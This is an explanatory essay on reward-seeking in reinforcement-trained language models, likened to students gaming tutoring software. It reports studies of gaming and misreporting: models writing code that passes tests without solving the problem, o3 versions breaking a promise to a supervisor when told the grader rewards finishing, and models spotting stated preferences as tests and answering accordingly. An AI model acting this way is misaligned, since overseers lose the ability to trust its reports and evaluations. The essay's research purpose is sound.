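In Anthropic's experiment, adding more varied situations to the safety training reduced misbehaviour in agentic tasks. There is some evidence that good conduct can spread, too. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce OpenAI's finding that rewarding qualities like truthfulness in realistic situations improves behaviour elsewhere. After 100 steps of such training, GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, behaved better in subjects it hadn't practised and on separate tests of alignment. The effect was much weaker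 in two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their training examples weren't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

### Students who learn to satisfy the tutor

A learner can also discover what the corrector checks and supply that. In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004) watched 70 school students using a tutoring program. Some kept asking for hints until the last one more or less gave them the answer. Others typed one number after another until the program accepted one. Baker and colleagues called both tactics "gaming the system".

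Students spent only about 3% of their time gaming the program, far less than they spent chatting about other things, but gaming was more strongly associated with poor learning than any other distraction. How often a student gamed the program predicted their post-test score about as strongly as their prior knowledge did. Gaming may not have caused the low scores, since students who are lost have more reason to game. Either way, the program's record would show a series of completed steps.

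A simple remedy for the tutor is a paper test with no hints or second tries, which separates students who can solve the problems from those who can only get the program to accept an answer.

### Models that side with their grader

Reinforcement learning gives a model a similar opportunity. A grader, such as a set of program tests or another model, scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

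Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that could write a program to pass its tests without solving the problem. The model reasons that a grader would probably notice, so it solves the problem properly. The work is honest, but that depends on the model's guess about the grader. A paper test would expose a student who games a tutor, because the student can't do the problems without help, but it won't expose this model, which can do them and will do so in any test it expects someone to mark.

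Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred double quotation marks in programs and that users preferred single ones, while the other learned the reverse. If each copy then favours the style it thinks the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'. The documents need to state both preferences because, in early trials with only one, models trained on the grader's preference sometimes inferred that users shared it, so following the grader could have been an attempt to please users.

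They measured the result as a difference in log-odds,

ln(*R*₁ / (1 − *R*₁)) − ln(*R*₂ / (1 − *R*₂)),

where *R*₁ is how often the model does something when it believes the grader wants it and the other party doesn't, and *R*₂ is how often it does the same thing when those preferences are swapped. A positive number means that the model sides with the grader.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish a programming task. The documents described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as disagreeing about whether finishing the task mattered more than honesty. The models were versions saved early and late in a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training.

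| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Before it read any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as in the first column. Telling it that the grader rewarded honesty made it honest, while telling it that the grader rewarded finishing changed almost nothing, perhaps because it already acted as if that were true. Someone who saw only the 9% might think the model had learned to keep promises.

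Across 14 programming tests and four saved versions, the tendency to side with the grader on quotation marks and two other matters of style rose during training, while preferences between users, leadership and an invented European law changed much less. The rise was clear in some tests and doubtful in others. The method also detected a known difference. The average shift towards the grader on one point of style was 33 percentage points in the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that other researchers had trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the corresponding figures were 2 and 15.

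*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this sort of training, and didn't find the effect. That counts against Meinke's remark that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, at least as a claim about all models. However, Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's measurements of more recent models. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training, and when researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell.

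### When varied practice favours the wrong lesson

Tutors vary practice so that students can't rely on remembered answers, and Anthropic's broader safety training took a similar approach. But graded tasks that differ in every other way still have a grader in common, so working out what the grader rewards is useful in all of them.

Reward can strengthen a trait that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to explain how a trait spreads through a population. Leaving out changes in the trait itself, the equation is

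change in the average trait = covariance(reward, trait) / average reward.

Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of attempts, and succeeds in 70% of those and 50% of the rest, for an average success rate of 52%. If training made each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success rate, the share with thoughts about the grader would rise to 0.07/0.52, or 13.5%, after one round. This would happen even though training rewarded only success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* examines features of a model's internal activity while it trained on school maths problems. A feature's correlation with reward at the start was associated with whether it later grew or shrank, though not with the exact size of the change.

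A toy model in *Physics of RL* shows where variety comes in. On each kind of task, the expected reward is

*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *l*,

where *p* is the chance that the model reasons about reward, *s* is how well it does when it reasons that way, and *l* is how well it does with skills that belong to that task. Training raises *p* whenever *s* is larger than *l*. The important assumption is that what a model learns about pleasing graders carries over from task to task, while its other skills mostly don't.

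A model that splits 1,000 practice attempts evenly among ten kinds of task gets 100 attempts at each task's own skill, but only ten if there are a hundred kinds. If reasoning about graders carries over completely between tasks, all 1,000 attempts can improve it in both cases, so greater variety leaves the specific skills further behind. According to *Physics of RL*, a model that starts out less inclined to reason about reward needs more variety before that habit dominates, but in the toy model it always does with enough variety.

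Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, turns this kind of argument into a formal framework and tests it on real training runs. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

Reasoning about the grader isn't the only habit that carries over between tasks. A reader of *Physics of RL* objected that arithmetic, which has nothing to do with seeking reward, probably carries over very well too. The rule "Delete what you created and nobody asked for" also works for debug files, scratch tables and test accounts, so variety should help the assistant learn that rule as well. Judging by the toy model, reasoning about the grader becomes more common only while it gets more reward than doing the job properly, so a grader that can't be fooled would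 remove its advantage.

A good grader doesn't remove a model's existing habit of seeking reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts the grader will score as well as one that intends to do what its developers want, so training has nothing to penalise. Adding more well-graded tasks wouldn't distinguish the two either.

The developer can still look for the difference. Suppose a script inspects the project folder after each session and reports leftover files, and the assistant has learned to leave none. The developer could limit the script to ".py" files and see whether leftover text files start to appear. An assistant that tidies up for the developer's sake should keep deleting them. It would be better for the assistant to discover this change while working than to be told about it, because Højmark and colleagues saw models recognise a stated preference as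 a test and answer accordingly.
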